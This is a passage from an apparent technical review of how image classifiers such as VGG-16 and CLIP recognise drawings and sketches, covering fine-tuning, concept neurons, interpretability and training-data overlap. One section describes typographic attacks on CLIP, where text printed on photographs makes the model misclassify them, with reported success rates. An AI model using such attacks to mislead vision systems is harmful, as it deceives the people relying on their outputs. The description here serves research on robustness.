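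Retraining provides firmer evidence. The team froze the first ten layers, which had been trained on photographs, and retrained the other six on about 51,000 pictures from ImageNet-Sketch. Accuracy on drawings rose from 14% to 79%, with no loss on photographs. Features learned almost entirely from photographs are therefore good enough for recognising detailed drawings if the later layers are trained to use them. The network trained on Stylized ImageNet has a weaker texture bias and also fits this account, since similarity fell less in its late layers and it recognised half of the drawings.

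Neither variant did well on sketches. Retraining raised the number of correct answers from one to nine out of 42, but the team found the change was not statistically significant. Singer and colleagues suggest that the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch may be too detailed to prepare a network for sparse ones, or that recognising very sparse sketches may require a way of processing overall shape that networks of this type lack. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and the frozen layers might also be discarding information needed to recognise sketches.

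Singer and colleagues attribute the misclassification of drawings more to readout, the step from features to class names, than to representation. But their readout includes six of the network's sixteen layers, three of them convolutional, whereas in CLIP the word usually refers to the final weights for each class.

### A network without the fall

Four years earlier, *Common Object Representations for Visual Production and Recognition* (Fan, Yamins and Turk-Browne, 2018) had reported the opposite pattern in the upper layers. The researchers used 8,400 drawings of 105 everyday objects, taken from an existing collection, and 22,843 ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object against natural backgrounds. In their network, the correlation between the two distance matrices grew with each layer, from 0.144 at the bottom to 0.547 at the top. They also directly correlated the activations for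 photographs and drawings of the same object, which representational similarity analysis does not do. This correlation was 0.072 in the bottom layer and 0.223 in the top one.

Both teams measured distance as 1 − *r* and then used Spearman's correlation, so the distance formula can't explain the disagreement. But Singer and colleagues compared single pictures, while Fan and colleagues first averaged the activations for all pictures of an object, about 80 drawings or 218 photographs. Averaging removes whatever is peculiar to one picture, such as the pose or the background, and leaves what the pictures have in common.

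This probably accounts for much of the difference in the lower layers, which respond to edges at particular places. A drawing that follows the contours of one photograph has its edges in the same places, so similarity can rise early. An average over 218 photographs in varied poses has no sharp contours for a drawing to match. Averaging may also have raised the scores in the upper layers by removing noise, but noise alone would not explain why similarity in VGG-16 rises and then falls sharply.

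The networks themselves better explain the upper layers. Fan and colleagues used a model whose developers had searched through many combinations of convolutional networks for one that recognised objects well. According to *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, which tested the same model, the search used pictures of objects on randomly chosen backgrounds, so the model could not identify an object from its background. Fan and colleagues describe the training set differently, as millions of photographs from hundreds of categories, none of which were among the 105 categories in their test. They add in a note that the layer comparison used an early version of the model, from before its developers began training the filters by backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting the weights in every layer.

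VGG-16's last layers, by contrast, were trained to separate 1,000 classes of photographs. If that specialisation causes the late fall, a model without such layers should not show one, and its "top" would correspond to somewhere in the middle of VGG-16. The two studies would then agree. This conjecture could be tested directly by running both sets of pictures through both networks, with and without averaging.

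The studies also seem to disagree on whether a classifier fitted to photographs can recognise drawings. Fan and colleagues built an online game in which 593 people drew objects with a mouse and a network guessed what they were. The network's readout had been fitted only to photographs of 64 objects, yet its first guess was right for 39.8% of the drawings, against 1.6% by chance. People naming drawings from the game got 70.2% right. Singer and colleagues trained a classifier to tell natural objects from manufactured ones, and it failed to carry over from photographs to drawings. However, it was a weak test because the classifier had at most 42 photographs to learn from.

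The 39.8% is not directly comparable with VGG-16's 14%, because the game's network had 64 possible answers and VGG-16 had 1,000. The players also saw the network's best guesses after every drawing and could adapt the next one, and their drawings of practised objects became easier for the network to recognise.

How well people recognise a sketch depends on the alternatives they choose from. *Pragmatic inference and visual abstraction enable contextual flexibility during visual communication* (Fan, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019) describes a drawing game between people. When the drawer's partner picked the object from four of different kinds, 99.7% of the choices were right. Other people saw the same quick sketches alongside all 32 objects in the study, including others of the same kind, and matched only 37.5% correctly.

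Fan and colleagues (2018) also report a higher figure, from a linear classifier that correctly identified 64.8% of the drawings in the existing collection using top-layer features and 18.6% using bottom-layer features. Their description suggests that they trained this classifier on other drawings from the same collection. If so, the result shows that the top layer contains enough information to tell drawn objects apart, but it does not measure transfer from photographs to drawings.

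### The same loss in CLIP

VGG-16 never recognised drawings well, so we need a different network, CLIP, to see how further training on photographs affects that ability. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a network on data for a particular task, in this case ImageNet's labelled photographs. OpenAI had refitted only CLIP's final weights, which lowered its accuracy on renditions by a few points. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) repeated this with the same CLIP model and also fine-tuned all of its layers. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and its last two rows are for a remedy explained below.

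| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 89.0 | 60.9 |
| Readout fitted to photographs | 85.2 | 85.3 | 58.7 |
| All layers fine-tuned on photographs | 86.2 | 79.8 | 57.9 |
| Average of zero-shot and fitted readout | 83.7 | 89.6 | 63.0 |
| Average of zero-shot and fully fine-tuned weights | 86.8 | 89.4 | 64.7 |

Full fine-tuning raised CLIP's accuracy on photographs by almost ten points but lowered it by 9.2 points on ImageNet-R, nearly doubling its error rate on renditions. Fitting only the readout, with the image encoder unchanged, lowered ImageNet-R accuracy by 3.7 points. On ImageNet-Sketch, accuracy fell by 2.2 points with the readout alone and by 3.0 with full fine-tuning, so most of the loss on sketches appears without any change in the features.

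Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) propose a theory of the additional damage in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, and prove it for a network with two linear layers. In their theory, training on photographs changes the features only in the directions in which photographs vary and leaves them unchanged in other directions, so features that used to fit together no longer do.

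A small example shows how fine-tuning on photographs can leave a network wrong about drawings. Suppose a network computes one feature, *z* = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂, and outputs *vz*. Photographs vary only in *x*₁, while drawings vary in both *x*₁ and *x*₂. The right answer is *x*₁ + *x*₂, and earlier training has left *b*₁ = *b*₂ = 1, so *v* = 1 would be right for every picture. But fine-tuning usually starts from an arbitrary readout, say *v* = 0.2. Training on photographs then raises *v* and *b*₁ together but leaves *b*₂ unchanged, because *x*₂ is always 0 in photographs. With very small steps, it stops at about *v* = 0.79 and *b*₁ = 1.26. Their product is 1, so the answers for photographs are right, but *x*₂ has a weight of only 0.79 instead of 1, so the answers for drawings are wrong.

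If the algorithm had first fitted *v* alone, it would have reached *v* = 1, leaving nothing for fine-tuning to correct. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend fitting the readout first and then fine-tuning all layers. They tested this method on networks pretrained in different ways, including CLIP, and on ten changes of test data. These included ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but also satellite pictures and others unrelated to renditions. Averaged over the ten, accuracy on the changed data was 66% when only the readout was fitted and 59% with ordinary fine-tuning. The two-step method was about ten points better than ordinary fine-tuning on the changed data and one point better on the original kind of data. As the theory predicts, it also altered the features less, by a factor of between ten and a hundred. Fine-tuning all layers at once could still be better where the pretrained features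 were poor or the new data differed little from the old.

The theory doesn't fully explain CLIP's drop in accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues started with CLIP's class-name embeddings as the readout, rather than an arbitrary one. These embeddings already classify three quarters of ImageNet correctly, yet full fine-tuning still lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by 9.2 points. A good starting readout may limit the damage, but it doesn't prevent it as completely as it does in the miniature network.

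Their own remedy, WiSE-FT, works after the event. It averages each weight of the original network, θ₀, with the corresponding weight of the fine-tuned one, θ₁:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

With α = 0.5, the averaged network recovered all the accuracy on renditions that CLIP had lost in fine-tuning, and it beat zero-shot CLIP by 3.8 points on sketches. It was also slightly more accurate on photographs than the fully fine-tuned network. CLIP can therefore learn ImageNet's photographs without losing accuracy on renditions, and something in those photographs also helps it recognise sketches.

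When two models differ only in their readout, averaging their weights is the same as averaging their scores, because each class score is linear in the readout's weights. Suppose that for a drawn lion the original readout gives "lion" 5 and "bear" 2, while the fitted one gives "lion" 3 and "bear" 4. The original favours "lion" by a wider margin than the fitted one favours "bear", so the averages are 4 and 3 and the combined model correctly chooses "lion". Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model typically has the wider margins on changed test sets, while the fitted one has them on ordinary photographs.

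It is much more surprising that averaging works for a whole network, which is not linear in its weights. Averaging two networks trained from separate random starts gives one that does no better than an untrained network. Averaging presumably works here because fine-tuning starts from θ₀ and stays in a region where every mixture of the two sets of weights still performs well, but Wortsman and colleagues treat the full explanation as an open problem. The method also improved a fine-tuned network that had not learned by matching images with text, so the effect does not depend on captions. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) points out that the weights can be averaged after any fine-tuning method, and combines averaging with its own method.

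How much fine-tuning harms recognition of renditions depends heavily on its settings. When Wortsman and colleagues changed only the size of the training steps for a smaller CLIP model, accuracy moved by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on the changed test sets. Someone who checks a fine-tuned model only on photographs would not notice the difference.

The table rows that share an encoder also allow a rough comparison between the effects of features and readout. With CLIP's features fixed, three different readouts score 60.9%, 58.7% and 63.0% on ImageNet-Sketch, a range of about four points. The ResNet-101 in OpenAI's comparison, whose readout was also fitted to ImageNet photographs, scored 25.2%, which is 33.5 points below the lowest of CLIP's three scores. Some of that gap is associated with CLIP's higher accuracy on photographs once its readout has been fitted to them.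 But switching between these readouts changes the sketch score by far less than the gap, so most of CLIP's advantage on sketches must be present in its embeddings.

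## Neurons that respond to a concept in any form

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, by Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI, describes concept neurons in CLIP's last layers, just before the embeddings that account for most of CLIP's advantage on sketches. Such neurons could make a classifier robust to renditions, because if the same neuron is active for a photographed spider and a drawn one, a single weight can connect both to the answer "spider". The paper gives good evidence that these neurons exist, but the evidence that CLIP needs them to recognise renditions is much weaker.

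### How OpenAI found the neurons

The team focused on RN50x4, a CLIP model whose image encoder is an enlarged ResNet-50. In a convolutional network, a "neuron" usually means one filter, and the last convolutional layer of RN50x4 has about 2,560 of them.

One way to learn what a neuron responds to is feature visualisation, which generates a picture that excites the neuron as much as possible. A program starts with an arbitrary picture, calculates which small change to each pixel would raise the neuron's activation, makes those changes and repeats. For a neuron that responds to several kinds of picture, this tends to produce a jumble of all of them or to show only one. The team therefore steered the procedure towards a theme, such as faces, logos or text. Let *g*(*x*) be the activations that picture *x* produces in a lower layer, and *f* the rest of the computation up to the neuron. A small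 classifier learns to tell pictures with the chosen theme from ordinary ones by their lower-layer activations, which gives it a list of weights *w*. The program then maximises

*f*(*g*(*x*)) + *w* · (*g*(*x*) ⊙ ∇*f*(*g*(*x*)))

where ∇*f* lists how much a small change in each lower-layer activation would change the neuron's activation, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The second term rewards features of the theme only to the extent that they excite the neuron.

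An artificial picture shows what can excite a neuron, but not necessarily what usually does, so the team also ran a large collection of real pictures through the network and looked at those that excited each neuron most. This is how Goh and his colleague Michael Petrov discovered the Spider-Man neuron. The neuron, number 244 in its layer, responds to comics, drawings and spider-themed icons as well as to photographs and the written word. For contrast, the team shows a face detector from Inception v1, an earlier network also known as GoogLeNet, that responds to photographed faces but hardly at all to drawn faces or text.

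The pictures that excite a neuron most are extreme cases, so for a few neurons the team also examined weaker responses. They divided the range of activation into equal bands, drew the same number of pictures from each band, and had a person sort the pictures into categories without knowing how strongly each had excited the neuron. The sample for a neuron that responds to Donald Trump contained about 650 pictures. More than 90% of those with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, including caricatures and effigies. Pictures of people associated with him, such as Mike Pence, excited the neuron less.

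This sorting measures what share of a neuron's strong responses are correct. As Goh and colleagues acknowledge, it does not measure how many pictures of the concept the neuron misses. Suppose a collection contains 100 drawings of spiders, and a neuron responds strongly to ten of them and to nothing else. Every strong response is correct, yet the neuron misses 90% of the drawings. To explain high accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a neuron has to respond to most drawings of its concept, and a display of well-chosen examples can't establish that.

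Concept neurons do not seem to be rare, though. The team found them in every CLIP model they examined, including neurons for emotions, regions of the world, holidays and brands. In a random sample of 50 neurons from the layer, they judged 76% to be interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%). Another 18% were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things, and the team could not interpret the remaining 6%. But "interpretable" here means that a person could say what the neuron responds to, so the 76% does not measure how many neurons respond equally well to photographs and drawings.

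Some of the interpretable neurons respond to the form of a picture. OpenAI lists neurons for art styles and one for signs of digital alteration. CLIP's last layers therefore keep some information about whether a picture is a photograph or a painting. They seem to represent what a picture shows and how it was made partly in separate units, so a classifier can ignore style by giving the style units little weight. This is weaker than representing the whole picture independently of its form, but it could be enough for classifying renditions.

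### From neurons to class names

To see how such neurons produce an answer, the team fitted a sparse linear probe to ImageNet. The fitting procedure sets nearly all of the probe's weights to zero, leaving about three neurons per class. The right class was among the probe's five highest-scoring classes for 56.4% of the pictures, compared with 0.5% for five random guesses out of 1,000 classes.

The remaining weights are easy to interpret. One neuron responds to birds and counts towards bald eagle, magpie, albatross and other birds. A neuron for string instruments counts towards violin, banjo and acoustic guitar, and an underwater neuron counts towards a group of classes that involve water. Most of these neurons respond to something broader than a single ImageNet class. A neuron that responds to every drawn dog would help a classifier recognise a dog, but other neurons would still have to distinguish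 a Siberian husky from a papillon. ImageNet-Sketch includes many dog breeds, so a classifier needs more than broad concept neurons to score well on it.

In zero-shot classification, the weights come from the class name. If one ignores how CLIP combines different positions in the picture, the score for a picture with neuron activations *x* and a phrase with embedding *v* is approximately

score = *x* · (*Mv*) / (|*x*| |*v*|)

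where *M* is a fixed matrix of learned weights. The product *Mv* gives each neuron a weight for that phrase, just as a probe would. The team used this to see how CLIP represents emotions for which it has no single neuron. For "jealous", the largest weights fell on a neuron for success and one for grumpiness. They checked the approximation by presenting a blank picture and artificially raising the activation of the most heavily weighted neuron, and the score for the emotion word rose as predicted. So at least some concept neurons do affect CLIP's answers, although an artificial boost on a blank picture gives no measure of how much CLIP depends on them for ordinary pictures or drawings.

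### Concepts without a neuron of their own

CLIP can often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, and sometimes even which neighbourhood. But OpenAI could not find a San Francisco neuron, and CLIP did not seem to represent the city by combining neurons for simpler concepts such as "California" and "city". The great majority of people CLIP recognises also have no neuron of their own.

OpenAI suspected that the network stores such knowledge as a direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons, or in some more complicated form. If three neurons have activations 2, 0 and 1, the combination 0.5*a*₁ + 0.3*a*₂ + *a*₃ equals 2, and a readout can use that number just as well as a single neuron's activation. A combination can respond to San Francisco in photographs and paintings even if no single neuron in it does.

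The San Francisco case shows that a model can recognise a concept without a neuron dedicated to it. OpenAI's explanation of CLIP's robustness is therefore more plausible if it also covers directions (combinations of neurons) that respond to a concept in any form. This broader version is harder to test because the number of possible combinations is unlimited, and the final score for a class is already one such combination.

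### Typographic attacks

A neuron that responds to many forms of a concept can also respond to misleading ones. In CLIP, a finance neuron, number 1330, responds to pictures of piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Writing dollar signs across a photograph of a dog activates this neuron and raises the score for "piggy bank", so CLIP may choose that class even though the dog is still clearly visible. OpenAI called this a typographic attack. The attacker doesn't need to know the network's weights, and a handwritten label on an apple can be enough to cause a misclassification.

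To measure the effect, the team printed a word or string at the same eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs. An attack succeeded if it changed the top prediction of the classifier, a linear probe on RN50x4, to the target class. The probe had labelled 74.2% of the unaltered photographs correctly.

| Text on the picture | Target class | Pixels changed (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
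| trash | waste container | 7.6 | 95.4 |
| shark | great white shark | 8.3 | 62.2 |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4 | 46.5 |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 7.0 | 36.4 |

The team had looked for texts that worked well, so these rates are not typical of all words. They found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by examining neurons that responded to text, and others, such as "pizza" and "iPod", by trying the names of ImageNet classes.

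Neither "meow" nor "$$$" is the name of a class, yet both work as attacks, which suggests that CLIP associates the text with a concept and doesn't only match the spelling of a label. The team predicted several of the attacks from what the concept neurons responded to, which makes it more likely that these neurons affect CLIP's answers. But adding text to a picture changes many activations at once, and the finance neuron may be only one of several causes of the answer "piggy bank". A stricter experiment would show CLIP the dog with the dollar signs while holding the finance neuron at its value for the dog alone. If CLIP then answered "dog" again, the neuron would be responsible for the error.

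Even that result would concern written words. A network might use different units to read the word "spider" and to recognise a pencil drawing of a spider, so success with written words is only indirect evidence about drawings.

### What a causal test needs

Researchers in this field often remove a unit and measure what the network can no longer do. The teaching notes *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describe a VGG-16 trained to recognise scenes, in which one unit responded to snow. Setting that unit to zero lowered accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%.

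A test of OpenAI's explanation would remove concept neurons from CLIP and compare the loss on renditions with the loss on photographs of the same classes. Let *R*₀ and *P*₀ be the accuracies on renditions and photographs before the removal, and *R*₁ and *P*₁ the accuracies afterwards. The quantity of interest is

extra loss = (*R*₀ − *R*₁) − (*P*₀ − *P*₁)

As an invented example, if disabling the concept neurons lowered CLIP's accuracy from 89% to 74% on renditions and from 93% to 90% on photographs, the loss would be 12 points larger on renditions. That would suggest that CLIP can often recognise a photographed object from other cues, such as texture, but relies on the concept neurons when those cues are missing.

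The researcher would have to choose the neurons using pictures outside the test sets, or the selection would partly determine the result. Replacing a neuron's activation with its average is also better than replacing it with zero, which the network may rarely encounter. When the test pictures are drawings, the average should come from drawings, because an average over photographs could disrupt the network more on drawings simply by being unusual for them.

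A control is even more important, because any damage to the network will reduce accuracy more on renditions if CLIP's scores for the right and wrong classes are closer together there. The researcher should therefore run a separate test that removes other neurons, chosen so that accuracy on photographs falls by the same three points. If accuracy on renditions again falls by 15 points, the concept neurons are no more important for recognising renditions than the other neurons.

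Some outcomes would remain ambiguous. A small loss on both kinds of picture could mean that CLIP doesn't use the neurons, or that other units carry the same information and compensate. Large and equal losses would show that recognising both photographs and drawings depends on the neurons. A form-independent code through which all recognition passes would produce this result, but so might damage to any important part of the network. Repeating the removal class by class would help distinguish the two, since removing a spider neuron should impair recognition of drawn spiders much more than drawn teapots if the neuron specifically supports recognising spiders.

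*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* does not include this comparison. Its causal evidence comes from the artificial boosts and the typographic attacks, but its main evidence that neurons respond to drawings is observational.

### Taking CLIP apart

Later work has made the necessary interventions easier. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, worked with CLIP models of the same family as the one in which OpenAI found the Spider-Man neuron. In these models, a final attention layer condenses the last convolutional layer into the embedding. It has several parts called heads, each of which takes its own weighted average over the positions in the picture. Every neuron feeds every head, and the embedding *u* is the sum of what passes along all these paths:

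*u* = Σₙ Σₕ *r*ₙₕ

where *r*ₙₕ is the contribution of neuron *n* through head *h*. Because each contribution is a list of numbers of the same kind as a text embedding, one can compare it directly with words.

Bu and Gandelsman replaced some contributions with their averages and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet's validation photographs. Keeping only the largest 20% of neuron–head pairs lowered accuracy by only about 5%. The effect was much less concentrated among whole neurons, since keeping the top 10% of them gave an accuracy nearly 38 points lower than keeping the top 10% of pairs. The classification of a photograph thus depends on many neurons, each of which may matter through only some of its paths.

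A neuron can also contribute different things through different heads. Neuron 624 in their model responds to butterflies in general, but its path through head 21 is most active for butterfly clothing. When the researchers allowed each neuron–head pair only one direction in the embedding, accuracy stayed at 70.7%, but allowing each whole neuron only one direction lowered it to 66.9%. A neuron that seems to respond alike to all forms of a butterfly may therefore pass some of them on through different heads, so removing neuron–head pairs might give a clearer result in the causal test than removing single neurons. Bu and Gandelsman tested accuracy on photographs, so their results don't show whether renditions depend on different paths.

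Many CLIP models use a vision transformer instead of a ResNet. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, divided the embeddings of such models into contributions from layers and attention heads. They replaced contributions with their averages and found that nearly all the direct effect on the embedding comes from the last four attention layers. Earlier layers also affect the embedding by supplying input to later ones, but this method does not measure that indirect effect.

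To find out what a head contributes, the algorithm starts with a large pool of written descriptions. It picks the description whose embedding accounts for the most variation in the head's output across images, subtracts that part, and repeats the search on what remains. The top descriptions for one head were a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval. Other heads specialised in colours, letters, counting or places. The top descriptions for a texture head were pointillist artwork and artwork with a woven basket design.

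Gandelsman and colleagues also used these labels in an experiment much like the test described above. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures whose backgrounds can mislead a classifier, they removed the heads associated with the misleading cue. Accuracy on the lowest-scoring group of pictures rose from 48% to 73%. The experiment shows that parts of CLIP can affect different kinds of picture very differently, and that one can predict these differences from the parts' text labels. One could remove the shape head in the same way and see whether accuracy falls more on sketches than on photographs. In these transformers, individual heads specialise in properties such as shape or colour, so recognising a concept like "spider" probably involves several heads.

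### What robust models have in common

Another approach is to compare many models and look for properties that only the robust ones share. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) examined 39 models, including 16 robust zero-shot CLIP encoders. It compared these encoders with their fine-tuned versions, networks trained only on ImageNet's labels, and CLIP models trained on ImageNet pictures and their original web texts. This last group learned from language but was not robust.

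In many robust models, a few numbers in the embedding were far larger than the rest. Crabbé and colleagues call them outlier features and detect them by kurtosis. For an embedding *h* of *d* numbers with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

kurtosis = (1/*d*) Σᵢ ((*h*ᵢ − μ)/σ)⁴

and the team averages this over all test pictures. Numbers drawn from a normal distribution give about 3. The fourth power makes the measure very sensitive to single large values, so a list of 99 zeros and a single 1 has a kurtosis of about 98. Kurtosis was close to 3 in the networks trained only on ImageNet and in the non-robust CLIP models, and often far above 3 in the robust ones. It fell when the team fine-tuned a robust model on photographs. When they mixed the original and fine-tuned weights in varying proportions, as WiSE-FT does, kurtosis rose and fell closely with effective robustness.

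This is a correlation, and Crabbé and colleagues suspect that training on larger and more varied data causes both the outlier features and the robustness. Their robustness score also averages over five test sets, and only two of them, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, consist of renditions. Outlier features are also not the same as concept neurons, because high kurtosis indicates that some number in the embedding is very large, regardless of what it represents.

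To study meaning more directly, the team looked for directions that are strongly activated and also have a large weight in the readout. In OpenAI's two smaller transformer models, the most prominent direction corresponded best to the concepts "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated". In the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, it corresponded to "knitted" and "chequered". After fine-tuning, more specific concepts such as a tennis court or a flight of stairs took their place. If concept neurons were the main mark of a robust model, its most prominent direction would probably not represent a regular pattern.

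Crabbé and colleagues also counted concepts, using 63,305 images labelled with 1,197 scenes, objects, parts, textures, colours and materials. They counted a concept as encoded if a single direction in the model separated pictures with and without it very reliably (an average precision of at least 0.9). Robust CLIP models encoded more concepts than fine-tuned models or networks trained only on ImageNet's labels. But some non-robust CLIP models encoded about as many as the robust ones, so encoding many concepts is evidently not enough for robustness. In most of the zero-shot models, each direction encoded more than ten concepts on average. However, the count did not require a direction to respond to the same concept in both photographs and drawings, and OpenAI's explanation depends on that property.

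### Features from sparse autoencoders

If directions mix many concepts, one remedy is to split them up. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an embedding as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) use one on CLIP. For an embedding *z*, the features are

*f*(*z*) = max(0, *Az*)

and a second matrix *B* turns them back into an approximation of *z*. Training adjusts both matrices to minimise

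|*z* − *B f*(*z*)|² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*z*)

so that the features preserve the embedding while their total activation stays small. Choi and Lim trained the autoencoder on ImageNet's training photographs and expanded embeddings of 1,024 numbers, taken from CLIP's second-to-last layer, into 32,768 features. They discarded features that were always weak or active too often, which left 3,103. GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, named each of these from the five pictures that excited it most.

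For each ImageNet class, the method then separates target concepts from the rest. A turtle's shell is a target concept for "sea turtle" because hiding it makes the picture match the class name less well, while the shell alone still matches. A beach is a bias concept because it often appears in the class's photographs but isn't part of the animal. Choi and Lim sorted test pictures into four groups by whether target and bias concepts were each stronger or weaker than their average in the class's training photographs. They then measured the accuracy of 34 models trained on ImageNet, including VGGs, ResNets and transformers.

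Accuracy was highest for pictures in which both the target and bias concepts were strong. It was lower when only the target concepts were strong, lower still when only the bias concepts were strong, and lowest when both were weak. The order was the same on ImageNet-Sketch, but overall accuracy was much lower. Models that did better on the easiest group also tended to do better on the hardest.

This does not show that the 34 models use the features, because the features come from CLIP. A sketch in which CLIP's turtle-shell feature is weak may simply be a poor drawing of a turtle, which would be hard for any model to classify. Choi and Lim also observed that in most pictures from ImageNet-Sketch, the target concepts were about as strong as in a typical photograph of the class, even though the autoencoder had found these features in photographs. This is some of the best evidence that CLIP contains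 features that respond to an object in more than one form, because it covers a whole test set, whereas OpenAI had mostly shown selected examples. A causal test would remove the target features from CLIP's embeddings and compare the losses on sketches and photographs.

### Forcing a classifier to use concepts

Engineers can also build concepts into a classifier. A concept bottleneck model first estimates a set of named concepts, such as wing colour or beak shape, and then chooses a class from those estimates alone. If classifying images by concepts were enough to make a network robust, these models should be more robust than ordinary ones.

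Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, compared a concept bottleneck model with an ordinary classifier built on the same ResNet-50 backbone. They generated images of birds and of ten common kinds of object, then counted how often each model changed its answer when they altered the images. Some alterations slightly shifted the image generator's internal code, and others switched individual concepts on or off before the generator drew the picture. On the birds, the concept model changed its answer more often than the ordinary one at every strength of alteration, but after correction for multiple comparisons the difference was statistically significant only when five concepts were switched. On the other objects, both models almost never changed their answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a concept bottleneck does not uniformly improve robustness and that its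 effect depends on the kind of change, how similar the classes are and which concepts are chosen.

They did not test the models on renditions, and a bottleneck of 15 bird attributes chosen by people is very different from the thousands of features that CLIP learns. But the result counts against the assumption that a classifier becomes robust just because it works with concepts. The concept estimates also have to be stable. A unit labelled "beak" helps with drawings only if it still responds when the beak is two pencil lines, and whether a network learns such a unit may depend on its training images.

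## Sketches and paintings in the training data

CLIP may recognise sketches simply because it trained on sketches from the web. On this account, it is no better than older classifiers at applying what it learns from photographs to drawings, and it does better on ImageNet-Sketch because its training data, unlike ImageNet, covers that kind of image. A CLIP model trained without renditions should then do about as badly on them as an ImageNet network, and as well on photographs as ordinary CLIP.

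A comparison of two CLIP models suggests that the choice of training pictures affects how well a model recognises sketches. One model is OpenAI's, and the other is OpenCLIP, an open-source version trained on LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million web images with their texts. Both are of the type ViT-B/32, a small vision transformer that is much less accurate than OpenAI's best CLIP. Mayilvahanan and colleagues list scores for both models, which each classify about 63% of ImageNet correctly. OpenCLIP scores higher than OpenAI's model on ImageNet-Sketch (49.4% against 42.3%) but lower on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A (21.6% against 31.4%). The two models share a design and a training method, so most of the difference probably comes from the pictures.

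### Removing the closest matches

In 2023, Mayilvahanan's team tested whether CLIP owes its accuracy to training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures. They measured resemblance by the cosine similarity between two image embeddings, *u*, from an existing CLIP model. For a test picture *t* and a training collection *D*, the nearest-neighbour similarity is

*s*(*t*, *D*) = the largest value of cos(*u*ₜ, *u*ₓ) over all pictures *x* in *D*

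and a value near 1 means that the collection contains a nearly identical picture.

Only about 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch have a near duplicate in LAION-400M, so copying can't account for more than about three points of accuracy. But looser matches are common. For 98% of the sketches, LAION-400M contains a picture more similar to the sketch than anything in ImageNet's training set. The same is true of only 17% of ImageNet's validation photographs.

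CLIP was also more accurate on sketches with close matches. It classified 35% correctly where the nearest-neighbour similarity was about 0.38, and up to 69% where it was close to 1. The close matches may not be the cause, since a clearly drawn picture of a popular subject is likely both to have many similar pictures on the web and to be easy to recognise. To test this, the team removed pictures from the training data and trained CLIP again. They saved computing time by using LAION-200M, a version of the collection without duplicates and near duplicates, which gives almost the same accuracy.

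Removing the 50 million or more pictures most similar to ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on sketches much more than removing the same number at random. In several cases, removing the similar pictures raised accuracy on photographed house numbers and handwritten digits, which look nothing like ImageNet. This is evidence that those pictures were not simply the best training material for any purpose.

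Such large cuts remove far more than the close matches, so the main experiment used a narrower rule. The team calls the full set of nearest-neighbour similarities between a training collection and a test set the similarity gap. They wanted LAION to have the same similarity gap to ImageNet-Sketch as ImageNet has. For every test sketch *t*, they deleted each LAION picture *x* for which

cos(*u*ₜ, *u*ₓ) > *s*(*t*, ImageNet)

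Suppose the ImageNet picture closest to a drawing of a dog has a similarity of 0.60 to it, and LAION contains three other drawings of dogs with similarities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.58. The rule deletes the first two and keeps the third. The team also added ImageNet's training photographs to LAION, captioned "a photo of a" followed by the class name, so that the closest picture remaining in LAION was exactly as close as the closest one in ImageNet.

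The table shows the accuracy in per cent of CLIP models trained before and after this pruning.

| Training collection | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M plus ImageNet | none | 68.66 | 50.21 | 72.90 |
| Pruned against ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34 | 44.78 | 69.35 |
| Pruned against ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71 | 46.92 | 69.48 |
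| Pruned against six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.05 | 44.12 | 67.88 |

Pruning close matches to ImageNet-Sketch from the training data lowered CLIP's accuracy on sketches by 5.4 points. The line that defines effective robustness predicts that a network trained on ImageNet that scores 68% on ordinary photographs will get only about 14% of the sketches right. CLIP beat that prediction by about 36 points before the pruning and about 31 afterwards, so the deleted pictures accounted for roughly a seventh of its lead. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches contribute to CLIP's accuracy but are not its main source.

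### What the pruning left behind

The rule made LAION and ImageNet equal only in how similar their closest picture was to each test image. For ImageNet-Sketch, the team counted 8.9 million pictures within 10% of the cut-off in the pruned LAION collection, almost 70 times the 131,000 in ImageNet. The rule also let many LAION drawings stay wherever ImageNet contains a drawing of its own, because that drawing sets a high cut-off.

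The team also acknowledged that deleting drawings of dogs leaves drawings of cats, which CLIP might have combined with photographs of dogs to recognise drawn dogs. Removing every drawing would require a nearly perfect domain classifier (a program that sorts pictures by style) and a decision on awkward cases such as tattoos or small drawings on photographed objects. In 2023 the team considered this task too vague to attempt.

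A year later, much of the same team attempted this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). The paper distinguishes copies of test images in the training data from domain contamination, the presence of images in the test set's style, whatever they show. The earlier pruning had dealt with copies and near copies but not with domain contamination.

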